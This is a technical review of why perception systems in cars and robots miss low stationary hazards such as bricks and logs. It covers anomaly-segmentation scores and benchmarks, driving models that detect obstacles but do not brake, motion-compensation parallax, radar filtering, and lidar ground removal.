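Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels that belong to no class the model was trained on. The simplest method gives each pixel the score 1 − max_k p_k, where p_k is the model's predicted probability for class k, and flags the pixel if the score exceeds a threshold. The score is high when every class has a low probability.

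Softmax, however, depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size. With two classes, logits of 10 and 7 give the top class a probability of 0.95, and so do logits of 3 and 0. The second pair shows much weaker support for either class, which might indicate an unknown object. The max-logit method therefore uses the negative of the largest logit, −max_k z_k, as the anomaly score, which gives −10 for the first pair and −3 for the second.

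Other methods train the network on examples of anomalies. In outlier exposure, researchers paste objects from general photo collections into street images and train the network to reject those pixels. Mu and colleagues argue that this mostly teaches networks to spot unfamiliar textures, so the networks miss a bin or cone that belongs in a street but not in the lane. Their own training set has more than 6,000 images in which they moved objects from ordinary street scenes onto the road.

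Scoring pixels one by one tends to produce scattered fragments. Mask-based methods instead predict a set of regions, often 100. Region i has a mask m_i(x), which gives the probability that pixel x belongs to it, and a probability c_ik for each class k. One common anomaly score is

1 − max_k Σ_i c_ik · m_i(x),

which is high where no region of a known class covers the pixel confidently.

Yan and Elger add a search for holes in the road mask. They fill in the mask's outline and treat the gaps as possible obstacles. A vision-language model, CLIP, compares the image patch at each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes, and the method lowers the anomaly score of any patch that matches one with a confidence above 0.8. This works well for unknown objects that the mask leaves out. But if an object looks so much like asphalt that the mask covers it, there is no gap, so CLIP never receives the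 patch.

Video methods use several frames because a real obstacle will still be there in the next frame, while a random error may not. This helps with errors that come and go between frames, but not when the network mistakes the object for road in every frame.

### What the scores measure

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really belong to obstacles, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the method flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds:

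AP = Σ_n (R_n − R_{n−1}) · P_n,

where P_n and R_n are precision and recall at the nth threshold. A perfect method scores 100%, while random guessing scores about the share of pixels that belong to obstacles.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the percentage of non-obstacle pixels that the method flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of obstacle pixels, so lower is better.

Component-level F1 counts objects instead of pixels. An object counts as found if the flagged area overlaps it sufficiently. With TP objects found, FN objects missed and FP false groups of pixels,

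F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The version written F1* averages this over several overlap requirements.

Suppose an image contains a crate of 9,600 pixels and four bricks of 100 pixels each. A method gives every crate pixel a higher anomaly score than any road pixel, but gives every brick pixel a lower score than any road pixel. The crate makes up 96% of the obstacle pixels, so AP is about 96% and FPR95 is zero, even though the method misses four of the five objects. Component-level F1 is 2/(2 + 0 + 4), or 33%.

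### The benchmarks and their scores

The 2016 Lost and Found dataset has 2,239 annotated frames from 13 street scenes, with 37 types of obstacle. Huang and colleagues note that nine of the objects in its test set are missing from the training set, which made the dataset suitable for anomaly segmentation as well as obstacle detection.

Fishyscapes, first published in 2019, turned part of Lost and Found into an anomaly benchmark, with 100 images for public validation. It also added a set of street images with pasted-in objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan followed in 2021 with component-level scores and two tracks, one for anomalies of all sizes and one for obstacles on the road. The obstacle track has 327 test images, some taken at night or in bad weather, and entrants cannot see the correct labels.

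Pixel scores have risen considerably since then. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, Yan and Elger list an average precision (AP) of 6.0% for softmax confidence, 18.8% for max-logit and 70.8% for RbA, a 2023 mask-based method that uses outlier exposure. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, Mu and colleagues list 5.0% for PEBAL, a 2022 method, and 95.3% for the more recent MultiShiftSeg.

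Rai and colleagues tested whether video would help further. They ran nine image-based methods, two existing video-based methods, and two new video methods of their own, CC-SAM2 and HM2F-Video, on four datasets from Germany, India and China. Both new methods use parts of SAM 2, a general model for outlining objects in video. The table shows some of the results on Lost and Found.

| Method | Input | AP | FPR95 | Component F1* |
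|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | Image | 7.3% | 56.1% | 35.6% |
| Max-logit | Image | 10.4% | 36.1% | 44.3% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Image | 15.0% | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| EAM | Image | 7.3% | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| RbA | Image | 43.0% | 94.4% | 7.5% |
| M2F-Video | Video | 60.5% | 27.3% | 37.3% |
| HM2F-Video | Video | 54.0% | 53.6% | 34.7% |
| CC-SAM2 | Video | 57.8% | 6.2% | 14.7% |

The pixel and component scores rank the methods very differently. CC-SAM2 has by far the lowest FPR95 but one of the lowest F1* scores, while EAM has the highest F1* and an FPR95 of 93%. EAM apparently outlines the obstacles it detects fairly well, but it rates some obstacle pixels as so ordinary that catching 95% of all obstacle pixels means flagging nearly the whole road. The scores don't show whether those pixels are the edges of many obstacles or the whole of a few. CC-SAM2 ranks most obstacle pixels above most road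 pixels, but the areas it flags match the objects' outlines poorly.

Even an FPR95 of 6.2% means many false detections. Random guessing scored an AP of 0.73%, so about 0.73% of the pixels belonged to obstacles. At 95% recall, CC-SAM2 would flag about nine wrong pixels for every correct one, too many for a car to brake at every detection.

Rai and colleagues conclude that using video significantly reduces false positives, but the Lost and Found results only partly support this. CC-SAM2 does very well on FPR95, but Mask2Anomaly, which uses single images, beats the other three video methods. On SOS, another of the four datasets, CC-SAM2's AP fell from 65% with two frames to 17% with eight. The annotated frames were about a third of a second apart, and a car at 30 m/s travels nearly 10 m in that time, so the images may have had too little in common.

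The test also leaves out the hardest obstacles, because Rai and colleagues removed every Lost and Found obstacle smaller than 225 pixels (15 by 15). With the focal length of 2,300 pixels that Pinggera and colleagues used, a 10 cm cube falls below that size beyond about 15 m, but a car at 50 km/h needs 23 m to stop. For objects of that size, the scores therefore cover only distances at which the car could no longer stop in time.

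In the comparison by Mu and colleagues, PixOOD has the best result of 2026 on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, with an AP of 93.6% and an FPR95 of 0.5%. Yan and Elger's comparison omits PixOOD and ranks their own 75.0% highest. Their method needs no retraining, so it is easier to add to an existing system. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) aligns image features with language and reports 69.5%, compared with 46.0% for Mask2Anomaly.

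No method performs best on every benchmark. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, PixOOD's AP drops to 68.9% and its FPR95 rises to 54.3%. LARAD scores 96.6% AP there but only 77.8% on Lost and Found, with an FPR95 of 11.6%. Mu and colleagues, who developed LARAD, attribute the weaker result to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. This is a serious weakness for detecting low stationary hazards, and averaging scores across benchmarks would hide it.

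### Driving models that produce no list of obstacles

Some newer systems plan a path directly from camera images, without first producing a list of obstacles. Many are vision-language-action models, which adapt a model trained on images and text so that it outputs driving actions. These systems can avoid an object without having a class for it. But a tester has no list of obstacles to check, so if the planned path runs into a log, it isn't clear whether the system failed to detect the log or detected it and failed to avoid it.

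Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, measured separately whether a driving model represents an obstacle internally and whether its planned path avoids it. They gave Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. In 58.1% of samples with an obstacle, the planned path ran into it. Yet a simple classifier reading the model's internal image data identified which scenes contained an obstacle with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.998, meaning it would rank a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one 99.8% of the time.

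The information was therefore available but had too little effect on the path. In recordings of real driving, the planned travel distance correlated with the car's recent speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object ahead (0.01). When Cercola and colleagues steered the path generator with the obstacle's exact position, without retraining the model, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. All the remaining collisions involved obstacles 8 m away, which was too close for the car to stop. The researchers caution that the classifier shows the information can be recovered but doesn't show that the model uses it.

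The result may not apply to low hazards, because the simulated obstacles were 8 to 30 m away and included cars and trucks. A brick at 90 m might leave no usable trace in the model's internal data, and then better braking would not help.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, directly in the car's path. An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of them in the front camera's images, but the six driving models tested mostly reacted weakly. Even in the best case, when Alpamayo 1.5 faced a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of its plans were unsafe. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted cars as stationary only a third of the time, perhaps because the cars ahead in its training data were usually moving.

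In ReCogDrive, one of the six models, more training on ordinary driving made the problem worse. Theodoridis and colleagues compared the share of safe plans when a stationary car was visible to the model and when it was not. At low speeds, making the car visible raised that share by 10.4 percentage points after the first training stage, 4.9 after the second and 3.3 after the third. Over the same stages, the model's score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8, so a developer watching only the benchmark would have missed the problem.

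Theodoridis and colleagues partly fixed the weakness by retraining the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, using edited scenes with obstacles and braking examples. On animals, which were absent from those scenes, the rise in safe plans went from 0.1 to 28.1 percentage points. This suggests that a model can learn to brake for a blocked path without seeing every kind of obstacle in training. However, the animals were standing, and the tests did not include low debris.

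*Fail2Drive* (2026) comes closer to the problem of unfamiliar debris by pairing simulated routes with and without a change, such as an obstacle the model has not seen before. Theodoridis and colleagues note that it found consistent drops in performance. These drops show that unfamiliar situations cause problems, but they do not measure how often a model misses a low object.

Waymo's WOD-E2E benchmark of real scenes has a category for debris, animals and damaged or flooded roads. *HERMES* (2026) reports scores for five driving models in this category, ranging from 6.1 to 7.4 out of 10. The scores measure how closely a planned path matches paths graded by human experts, not how often a model misses a hazard. The scoring compares positions only at 3 and 5 seconds. At 11 m/s or more, it deducts nothing for a sideways difference of up to 1 m at 3 seconds and 1.8 m at 5 seconds. If the best-rated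 path passes half a metre to one side of a brick, a plan that drives over the brick can receive the same score.

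## How correcting for the vehicle's own motion can hide a stationary object

A moving camera can in principle reveal an object that looks just like asphalt, because points raised above the road shift in the image slightly differently from the road behind them. But almost everything in the image shifts when the vehicle moves, so software first removes the changes that the vehicle's own movement causes. This step is called ego-motion compensation.

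A stationary object can disappear at this step in two ways. A motion detector is designed to detect things that move by themselves, so it discards any change in the image that the vehicle's movement explains. That includes a log on the road, however well the sensor recorded it. Structure from motion uses the vehicle's movement to work out the shape of the stationary scene, so it should find the log, but a low object changes the image so little that small errors can hide it. A sharper camera helps with this weak signal but doesn't stop a motion detector from discarding stationary objects.

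### Radar and other motion detectors

Radar measures how fast each reflecting point is approaching. If a car travels at speed v, a stationary point at an angle θ from its direction of travel approaches at v·cos θ. Subtracting this from the measured speed v_r leaves the point's own speed towards the car:

v_comp = v_r − v·cos θ.

The compensated speed is zero for a log, a bridge, a road sign and a manhole cover alike. *SAFERad* (2025), a framework for preparing radar data, keeps only points with a compensated speed of at least 0.5 m/s before looking for objects. Most automotive radars resolve speed to about 0.25 m/s, so this threshold also removes stationary points that appear to move slowly because of measurement error. The filter therefore removes every log, as well as any person lying still. Radar software commonly drops weak reflections too, which makes small objects even more likely to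 be missed.

Designers accept this loss because radar judges height poorly. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) attributes the problem to the small vertical angle the sensors cover, which makes it hard to tell a bridge from an obstacle in the lane. Approach speed helps little because it varies only slightly with height. For a car at 30 m/s, a bridge 50 m ahead and 4.5 m above the radar approaches only 0.12 m/s more slowly than an object level with the radar. With the radar 50 cm above the road, the approach speeds of a manhole cover and the top of a 10 cm object at that distance differ by about half a millimetre per second.

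Researchers have tried other ways to measure height. *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (2019) aimed to determine whether a car could drive over an obstacle 80 to 150 m away, the range that matters on a motorway. Other teams estimated the heights of kerbs and bricks. But in *Enhanced Radar Perception via Multi-Task Learning*, Sun, Mauro and colleagues (2024) considered several of these methods suitable only for single targets, not for traffic with many objects.

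Ford applies a similar rule after detection. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the limit at 62 mph. Ford adopted the rule to avoid sudden braking for signs, overpasses or bridge abutments.

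In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which includes this cruise control, hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph without braking. Three people died. Emergency braking, a separate function, did not activate either. In one of the crashes, the combined radar and camera data registered a stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 13 m away. The camera system had detected no threat, and NTSB concluded that the detection most likely came from the radar, which alone may not have been enough to trigger braking. A log on the road would usually reflect less of the radar signal than a car, and the sensors would never have detected it moving.

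These two kinds of filter fail at different stages. Deleting stationary points before detection causes perception to miss the object, whereas Ford's cruise-control rule ignores an object that perception has already reported. Ford's system also relies on a driver to watch the road, and a driverless vehicle has no such backup.

Camera software can have the same limitation. *Optical Flow in Mostly Rigid Scenes* (Wulff, Sevilla-Lara and Black, 2017) mentions methods that align video frames on a dominant surface, such as the ground, and then look only for small moving objects. The paper's own method also reconstructs the stationary part of the scene, so it has a chance of finding a log, though how good a chance depends on the geometry.

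### How far a low object shifts

To compare two frames, the software first warps the earlier one so that the road in it lines up with the road in the current one. The warp is a homography, a formula that gives each pixel's new position on the assumption that the pixel shows a flat surface. Elazab, Gräber and colleagues (2024), in *MonoPP*, write it as

H = K·(R + t·Nᵀ/h_c)·K⁻¹.

K holds the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and movement between the frames, N is the direction perpendicular to the road, and h_c is the camera's height above the road. If all of these are right, every point on a flat road lands exactly on its counterpart in the other frame. The shift that remains for a point above the road is its residual parallax.

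A camera 1.5 m above the road films a 10 cm object that is 51 m away in the earlier frame and 50 m away in the current one. In the earlier frame, the line of sight over the top of the object reaches the road at 54.64 m. The homography treats that pixel as road, so it maps it to 53.64 m after the car moves 1 m forward. The top of the object actually lines up with the road at 53.57 m, which is 7 cm closer. For an object of height h, a camera at height h_c and forward travel T, this gap is T·h/(h_c − h) at any distance.

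Seen from so far away, 7 cm of road covers very little of the image. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, as in the earlier stopping-distance table, the shift is about 0.07 pixels. The general formula is

u = −[γT/h_c / (1 − γT/h_c)]·(p − e), with γ = h/d.

Here d is the distance to the object, p is the pixel's position, and e is the epipole, the point in the image that the camera is moving towards. The sign of T depends on which frame comes first. (This γ has nothing to do with the threshold γ in Pinggera and colleagues' stereo method.) For low objects the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the shift is close to γ·(T/h_c)·|p − e|. For an object straight ahead on a level road, the distance from the epipole is f·(h_c − h)/d, which gives

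|u| ≈ f·h·(h_c − h)·T / (h_c·d²).

The object's height in the image shrinks in proportion to distance, but its parallax shrinks with the square of distance. The table shows both for the 10 cm object after 1 m of travel. The last column gives the height empty road would appear to have if the software's estimate of the road's tilt were off by 0.1°.

| Distance | Height in image | Residual parallax | False height from 0.1° of tilt |
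|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 pixels | 1.87 pixels | 1.7 cm |
| 20 m | 10 pixels | 0.47 pixels | 3.5 cm |
| 50 m | 4 pixels | 0.07 pixels | 8.7 cm |
| 90 m | 2.2 pixels | 0.02 pixels | 16 cm |

These shifts are for the object's top edge. The bottom touches the road and doesn't shift, so the average shift over the object is about half as large. If the software can match points between frames to within 0.1 pixels, the error in height is about 2 cm at 20 m but 12.5 cm at 50 m, which is more than the height of the object.

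Weak parallax is mainly a problem for fast vehicles that have to look far ahead. For a small robot with a camera 30 cm above the floor and a focal length of 600 pixels, a 3 cm hazard 1.3 m ahead shifts by almost a full pixel after 10 cm of travel.

### Pitch, crests and bad calibration

When a car brakes or crosses a joint in the road, its nose moves up or down. An uncorrected 0.1° change in the camera's pitch between frames shifts the image by about 3.5 pixels, which is nearly 50 times the object's parallax at 50 m and seven times its parallax at 20 m.

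The software can remove most of this error by fitting the homography to the road instead of calculating it from motion sensors. *DepthP+P* (Safadoust and Güney, 2023) matches pixels labelled as road between two frames and uses RANSAC to find the warp that best explains the matches. RANSAC fits a warp to each of many small random samples and keeps the one that agrees with the most points. A pitch change moves the object and the surrounding road by nearly the same amount, so a warp fitted to the road cancels that movement for both. This leaves the object's shift relative to the road, which is the quantity the software needs.

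The fit still needs enough good matches. Sui, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Road-aware Monocular Structure from Motion and Homography Estimation* that roads have weak texture and repetitive patterns, that other vehicles cover parts of them, and that the resulting warp may not correspond to the road at all. The far road also has little influence on the fit because it fills so little of the image. In the worked example, the road between 5 and 20 m fills 450 rows, while the stretch between 40 and 60 m fills only 25. The fit can therefore be excellent nearby but poor on the far road, where a fast car most needs it.

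Published tests may understate these difficulties. Safadoust and Güney used only images whose warp they could estimate accurately, and Sui and colleagues built their homography test set from image pairs with more than 50 evenly spread matches. Both choices are reasonable for training or measuring a method, but they exclude the frames in which alignment is most likely to fail.

On a crest, the road falls below the plane fitted to the nearer road. Suppose the road tilts downwards by 0.5° from 30 m onwards. At 50 m it lies 17 cm below the plane, so the top of a 10 cm object there is still 7 cm below the plane and looks like part of a dip. If the road tilts upwards by the same amount, empty road at 50 m appears 17 cm high. Raising the detection threshold to prevent false stops on such slopes will also hide the 10 cm object on a flat road. Wedel and Cremers (2009) showed that assuming flat ground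 produces errors in free space on undulating streets, and they modelled the road's profile with a flexible curve instead. However, a more flexible curve can bend over a wide, low object and represent it as a rise in the road.

Bumps also change the camera's direction of movement, and fitting the warp does not correct for this. If the camera descends 2 cm while moving forward 1 m, the epipole moves 40 pixels down the image, towards the object, and the object's parallax at 50 m falls from 0.07 to 0.02 pixels. If the camera rises by 2 cm instead, the parallax increases to about 0.13 pixels. A car coming off a bump can therefore briefly lose most of an already weak signal, although the next few frames may restore it.

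Bad calibration is more persistent. Szulc and Iwanowski (2026) found in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* that small errors in setting up a homography for fixed monitoring cameras cause systematic errors in distance. In a car, a wrong tilt setting would repeat the same error in every frame, which could create a blind spot. As the table shows, a tilt error of 0.1° produces a false height of 8.7 cm at 50 m. The same error in the opposite direction would cancel most of a 10 cm object's height. Sui and colleagues reduce this risk by training a network to estimate small corrections to the calibrated tilt and camera height in each frame.

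Matches on the obstacle can also be included in the fit. Sui and colleagues accepted a match as road in their test set if it agreed with the warp to within 0.5 pixels. In the worked example, the top of a 10 cm object at 20 m shifts by 0.47 pixels, so it would pass as road under the same tolerance. A small brick contributes too few matches to change the fit much. But if a mattress supplies half the matches on the far road, an ordinary least-squares fit could raise the estimated road surface there by roughly half the mattress's height, and the real road beside it would appear sunken.

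Choosing the road pixels with a segmentation network makes this more likely, because if the network labels the mattress as road, the alignment uses the mattress's pixels. *MonoPP* instead uses geometry to choose road pixels during training. It accepts central pixels that lie on a level surface and have γ no greater than 0.05, so the flat top of a 20 cm mattress qualifies at any distance beyond 4 m.

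### More travel, more frames and a second camera

Parallax grows with the distance travelled, so one remedy is to compare frames that are further apart. After 10 m of travel, the 10 cm object at 50 m has shifted by about 0.74 pixels, which good matching software could plausibly detect. A car at 30 m/s covers those 10 m in a third of a second.

But that car has to detect the object at 90 m. To get a shift of 0.7 pixels by then, it needs an earlier frame from about 120 m, where the object is only 1.7 pixels tall and hard to match. The road is also less likely to stay flat over 30 m of travel. The approach works much better at 50 km/h. The car then needs 23 m to stop, and the 5 m of travel before it is 23 m from the object gives a shift of 1.7 pixels.

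Elazab, Gräber and colleagues note that a car standing still or crawling in traffic cannot rely on its own movement to produce enough parallax. A taxi about to pull away gets none, even for an object just ahead.

Combining many frames can reduce random errors. Wulff and colleagues separate the residual parallax into a part that depends on the scene, γ, and a single number for the camera's movement in each frame. In a stationary scene, γ is the same for all frames that share a reference view, so the software can combine their estimates of it. For a single point at 50 m with independent matching errors of 0.1 pixels, about 16 pairs of frames taken 1 m apart would reduce the standard error to a third of the shift. But a crest or a bad calibration affects all the frames alike, so averaging does not remove the error it causes.

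Even processing whole recordings after the drive does not fully solve the problem. *GHOST* (2026) applied structure from motion to about a million frames of video from uncalibrated cameras and got usable results for about 650,000. It attributes the loss mainly to the unstructured footage, especially footage of driving straight ahead, where near-zero parallax sets a "fundamental geometric limit". A calibrated car with accurate motion sensors should do better, but the same geometric limit applies.

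Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has patented a multi-frame method. *Road vertical contour detection* describes aligning frames on the road, using the remaining image motion to measure how far the surface deviates from a plane, and combining the results into one road model. The remaining motion is the right signal to use, but a patent is not evidence of how small an object the system can detect.

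A second camera mounted beside the first gives much stronger parallax, because it views the object from the side instead of moving almost straight towards it. For cameras a distance B apart, the residual parallax is

|u| = f·B·h / (h_c·d).

With 30 cm between the cameras, the 10 cm object shifts by 0.8 pixels at 50 m and 0.44 pixels at 90 m. A single camera would have to travel almost 11 m to produce the same shift at 50 m. The two cameras capture their images at the same instant, so the method works when the car is stationary, and pitching between frames has no effect. This helps explain why Pinggera and colleagues could find 5 cm obstacles at 20 m with a stereo camera.

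Stereo still depends on the road model and on keeping the cameras aligned. If one camera turns sideways by 0.01° relative to the other, the images shift by 0.35 pixels, although fitting the alignment to the road can again remove most of this shift. Horizontal objects are harder to detect. A chain strung straight across the lane looks much the same after a sideways shift, so images from side-by-side cameras may have little to match except its links and ends.

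### Networks that estimate height above the road

A network can also learn to estimate γ from the small shifts and other clues in the image. In *Monocular Road Planar Parallax Estimation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such a network on frames aligned on the road, using lidar measurements as the correct answers.

The average error in height is a poor test of such a network. Most points close to the road surface belong to the road, so a network that predicted a perfectly flat surface would still have a small average error. To show that the network detects bricks, a test would need to score the points on bricks separately.

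A patent application by Stein, Blumenthal and colleagues at Mobileye also keeps motion as an input. Its network receives a sequence of images, the camera's movement and the epipole. *MonoPP* uses motion only during training, when a network that compares aligned frames is used to train a second network to estimate distance from a single image. This avoids the problem of a stationary car and makes the software fast enough for everyday use, but the network in the car now estimates distance from appearance, using what it learned from parallax in other scenes, rather than measuring parallax in the scene in front of it.

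*Gamma-from-Mono* (Elazab, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related tendency of networks that estimate distance to smooth away small bumps. Bare asphalt has little texture, so comparing frames during training gives the network little information about the road's exact shape. Training also commonly rewards smooth surfaces, so it barely penalizes the network for flattening a bump.

They illustrate this with a 15 cm speed bump and a tree, both 3 m away. Suppose a network flattens the bump completely and places it at 3.2 m, and places the tree at 3.5 m and gets its height wrong by 20 cm. The distance error is 20 cm for the bump and 50 cm for the tree, so flattening the bump looks like the smaller mistake. The error in γ is larger for the bump, at 0.050 compared with 0.038 for the tree.

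Their network, GfM, therefore predicts γ for each pixel of a single image, along with the direction N perpendicular to the road. It then calculates distance as

d = h_c / (γ + N·K⁻¹p).

If the assumed camera height is wrong, all the distances change by the same factor, but γ stays the same. Predicting the direction N instead of using its calibrated value reduced the average error in γ from 0.013 to 0.012 on KITTI, a set of street recordings. Elazab and colleagues link this difference to changes in the car's tilt as its suspension and load vary.

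The clearest evidence of smoothing comes from RSRD, a dataset of bumpy, uneven road surfaces. Two large general-purpose models, MoGe2 and UniDepthV2, visibly flattened its slopes and shallow undulations, giving γ close to zero where the road rose. Monodepth2, a smaller model, captured the road's shape poorly even after training on RSRD. Its average error in γ was 0.015, compared with 0.009 for GfM.

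MoGe2's error was far larger, at 0.142, but the comparison is less fair. The error fell to 0.027 when the researchers rescaled the model's distances to match the true median. Multiplying every distance by the same factor should not change γ, so much of the original error probably came from fitting a road plane to the model's output. The pictures of flattened roads are better evidence of smoothing than this average error.

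GfM is clearly better than *MonoPP* at short range. Its average distance error on KITTI was 5.8% within 20 m, against 6.7% for *MonoPP*, though the two were much closer over the full 80 m. But this accuracy doesn't show that GfM can find low stationary hazards. Its average γ error of 0.009 corresponds to 9 cm of height at 10 m and 18 cm at 20 m. One of the scores also counts a pixel as correct if its γ is within 0.01 of the true value, so a network could predict zero height for a 10 cm object more than 10 m away and all of the object's pixels would still count as correct.

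The tests measured road shape and general distance, but not how often GfM detected objects lying on the road. On RSRD, Elazab and colleagues trained GfM with the true camera positions, because estimating motion and shape together was unreliable on such plain surfaces. They also used images of only 640 × 192 pixels, which makes the shifts available during training even smaller. Once trained, GfM works from a single image, so if a segmentation network mistakes a dark tyre for a patch of asphalt, GfM may estimate it as flat for the same reason.

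## How removing the ground removes objects lying on it

Lidar, stereo cameras and depth cameras measure distance, so software can calculate an object's height instead of estimating it from appearance. But much of what these sensors measure is ground, and many systems delete those measurements before detecting obstacles. This step, called ground subtraction, can also delete the measurements of a low stationary hazard.

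Designers remove the ground points because a car and a pedestrian both touch the road, so clustering would merge them into one object if the road points stayed in. *ACZ-GSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) adds that removing the ground greatly reduces the computation in later steps.

### From measurements to clusters

The software first works out how high each measured point is. A depth camera gives a distance Z for every pixel. If the camera is level and h_c above a flat floor, a pixel v rows below the horizon shows a point at height

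h = h_c − v·Z/f,

where f is the focal length in pixels. Take the small robot from the previous section, with its camera 30 cm above the floor and a 3 cm hazard 1.3 m away. The line of sight over the top of the hazard would reach bare floor at 1.44 m, so the camera has to measure that pixel as 14 cm closer than the floor.

Stereo software measures disparity, the difference between a point's positions in the two cameras' images. For a flat road, disparity is B·v/h_c, where B is the distance between the cameras. A pixel with a larger disparity than the road would have in that row shows something above the road. Lidar points are already positions in space, so they don't need a disparity calculation.

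The next step is to fit a surface to the ground. The simplest surface is a single plane, which fails on hills. Patchwork++, a widely used lidar method from 2022, fits a separate plane to each of many zones around the vehicle. Stixels, a stereo method, fits a smooth curve to the road's profile. Other methods start near the vehicle and follow the ground outwards.

The software then deletes every point that lies within set limits of slope and height, and clusters the rest. The autonomous forklift in *ADAPT* (2025), for example, keeps the lidar points above an assumed ground plane, clusters and tracks them, and stops if it predicts a collision. A plank low enough to fall within the ground limits would never become a cluster, so the forklift would not stop for it.

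The lidar software in *FugSeg* (Li and Schwieger, 2026) divides the surroundings into 3° wedges and each wedge into cells about 1 m long. The lowest point in each cell represents the ground there. Working outwards, the software accepts a cell as ground if the slope changes by less than 7° from the previous one. It then interpolates a surface through the accepted cells and keeps points at least 15 cm above it as obstacles.

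A low object can pass both tests. On a level road, a 10 cm step between points 1 m apart is a slope of only 5.7°. If the lidar hits a plank but none of the road in the same cell, the software accepts the plank as ground. It then raises its estimate of the road surface to the plank's height, so the plank's points no longer stand out.

Within each 1° sector, Autoware's filter predicts the ground level from the last four ground cells. Under the documented rule, a point counts as an obstacle only if it exceeds both the 20 cm height threshold described earlier and a slope limit, which is 13° by default. At long range, the slope limit can hide objects taller than 20 cm. For example, if a lidar 1.5 m above the road has scan lines 0.24° apart, neighbouring lines reach the road about 7 m apart at a range of 50 m. If one of them hits a crate 25 cm above the road, the rise from the last ground point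 is only 2°, so the rule classes the hit as ground. By default, Autoware rechecks ground points from 20 m outwards, which may recover the crate.

### One threshold, two errors

The filter can mistake an obstacle for ground and delete it, or mistake ground for an obstacle and keep it. Palos and García (2026), in *GHySSeg*, call the first the safety-critical error, because it lets a vehicle drive into something it could have avoided. The second can cause false stops.

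The software calculates heights relative to the estimated ground, so an error in the ground model matters as much as an error in the measurement. If the model's slope is wrong by 0.2°, the estimated road at 50 m is about 17 cm too high or too low, almost three times the height of a flat brick. If the estimate is too high, the brick lies below the estimated road and the filter deletes it. If the estimate is too low, the empty road appears 17 cm high, and a filter with a 15 cm threshold reports an obstacle.

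Suppose the height errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The table shows how the threshold affects the top of a 10 cm object and 10,000 points of empty road.

| Height threshold | Chance of deleting the object's top | Road points kept as obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 16% | about 1,600 |
| 10 cm | 50% | about 230 |
| 15 cm | 84% | about 13 |
| 20 cm | 98% | fewer than 1 |

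None of these settings is satisfactory. Reducing the error helps much more than changing the threshold. With a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, a 5 cm threshold would delete the object's top only 2.3% of the time and keep only 2.3% of road points. Clustering can remove isolated false points, but a wrong ground model shifts neighbouring points together, so they can form a cluster that looks like an object.

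The table also understates how easily objects are removed, because it assumes that the lidar hits the top of the object. At 50 m, a 10 cm object spans about 0.11° vertically. The automotive lidar that Palos and García used has lines 0.24° apart, or 0.08° in a region of interest. At the wider spacing, the lines miss such an object about half the time. At the narrower spacing, one or two lines hit it, and a single hit could be anywhere between its base and its top. Even with a perfect ground model, a 5 cm threshold would remove half of those single hits.

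Developers often choose the height threshold by how accurately the filter classifies all points. Li and Schwieger tried 3,125 combinations of settings on 4,071 lidar scans of streets, including height thresholds from 5 to 25 cm, and kept the combination with the highest average F1 for ground points. Low hazards barely affect that score. If a scan contains 50,000 ground points and the filter wrongly labels five points on a brick as ground, F1 falls by 0.005 percentage points. The 15 cm threshold they selected is a sensible choice for separating streets from cars and buildings, but the search does not show that the filter will keep points from a brick.

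### A dump truck on rough ground

In *Autoware in Construction*, Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026) report this trade-off from a construction site, where they equipped a large dump truck with lidar and adapted Autoware to drive it. Depending on the thresholds, Autoware's ground filter either marked uneven ground as obstacles or classed small obstacles such as rocks as ground.

This is good evidence that adjusting the thresholds doesn't solve the problem on such terrain. It doesn't show how often the truck would miss a rock, because Otsuki and colleagues didn't publish the two sets of thresholds or an error count. A paved road should also allow tighter thresholds than a construction site.

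In an off-road scene, a newer method, GSeg3D, kept a mannequin, a vehicle and vegetation as obstacles and labelled the uneven terrain as ground, while Autoware's filter mislabelled parts of those objects. This is encouraging, but the mannequin and vehicle are much larger than the rocks that caused the problem.

A better estimate of height would not be enough to determine what the truck can drive over. Otsuki and colleagues note that the truck may be able to cross a rut 30 cm deep but should avoid a rock 30 cm high, and that what it can drive over also depends on its load and movement.

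The truck's software has a second deletion step, meant to remove dust. It marks weak lidar returns before ground subtraction, and afterwards deletes the marked points that remain above the ground. In the tests, the cones and mannequin returned strong signals, so the software kept them, but a dark or muddy object might return a weak signal and be deleted as dust.

Deleting points can also undo a neural network's correct detection. Autoware's *obstacle pointcloud based validator node Incorrectly removes the small DetectedObjects (traffic cone)*, a user's bug report on an older version, describes traffic cones that the neural network detected but the point-cloud validator then removed. The report gives no cause. Many cones are taller than 20 cm, so the height threshold alone may not explain the removals. Another possibility is that each cone had too few points.

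### New methods for very small obstacles

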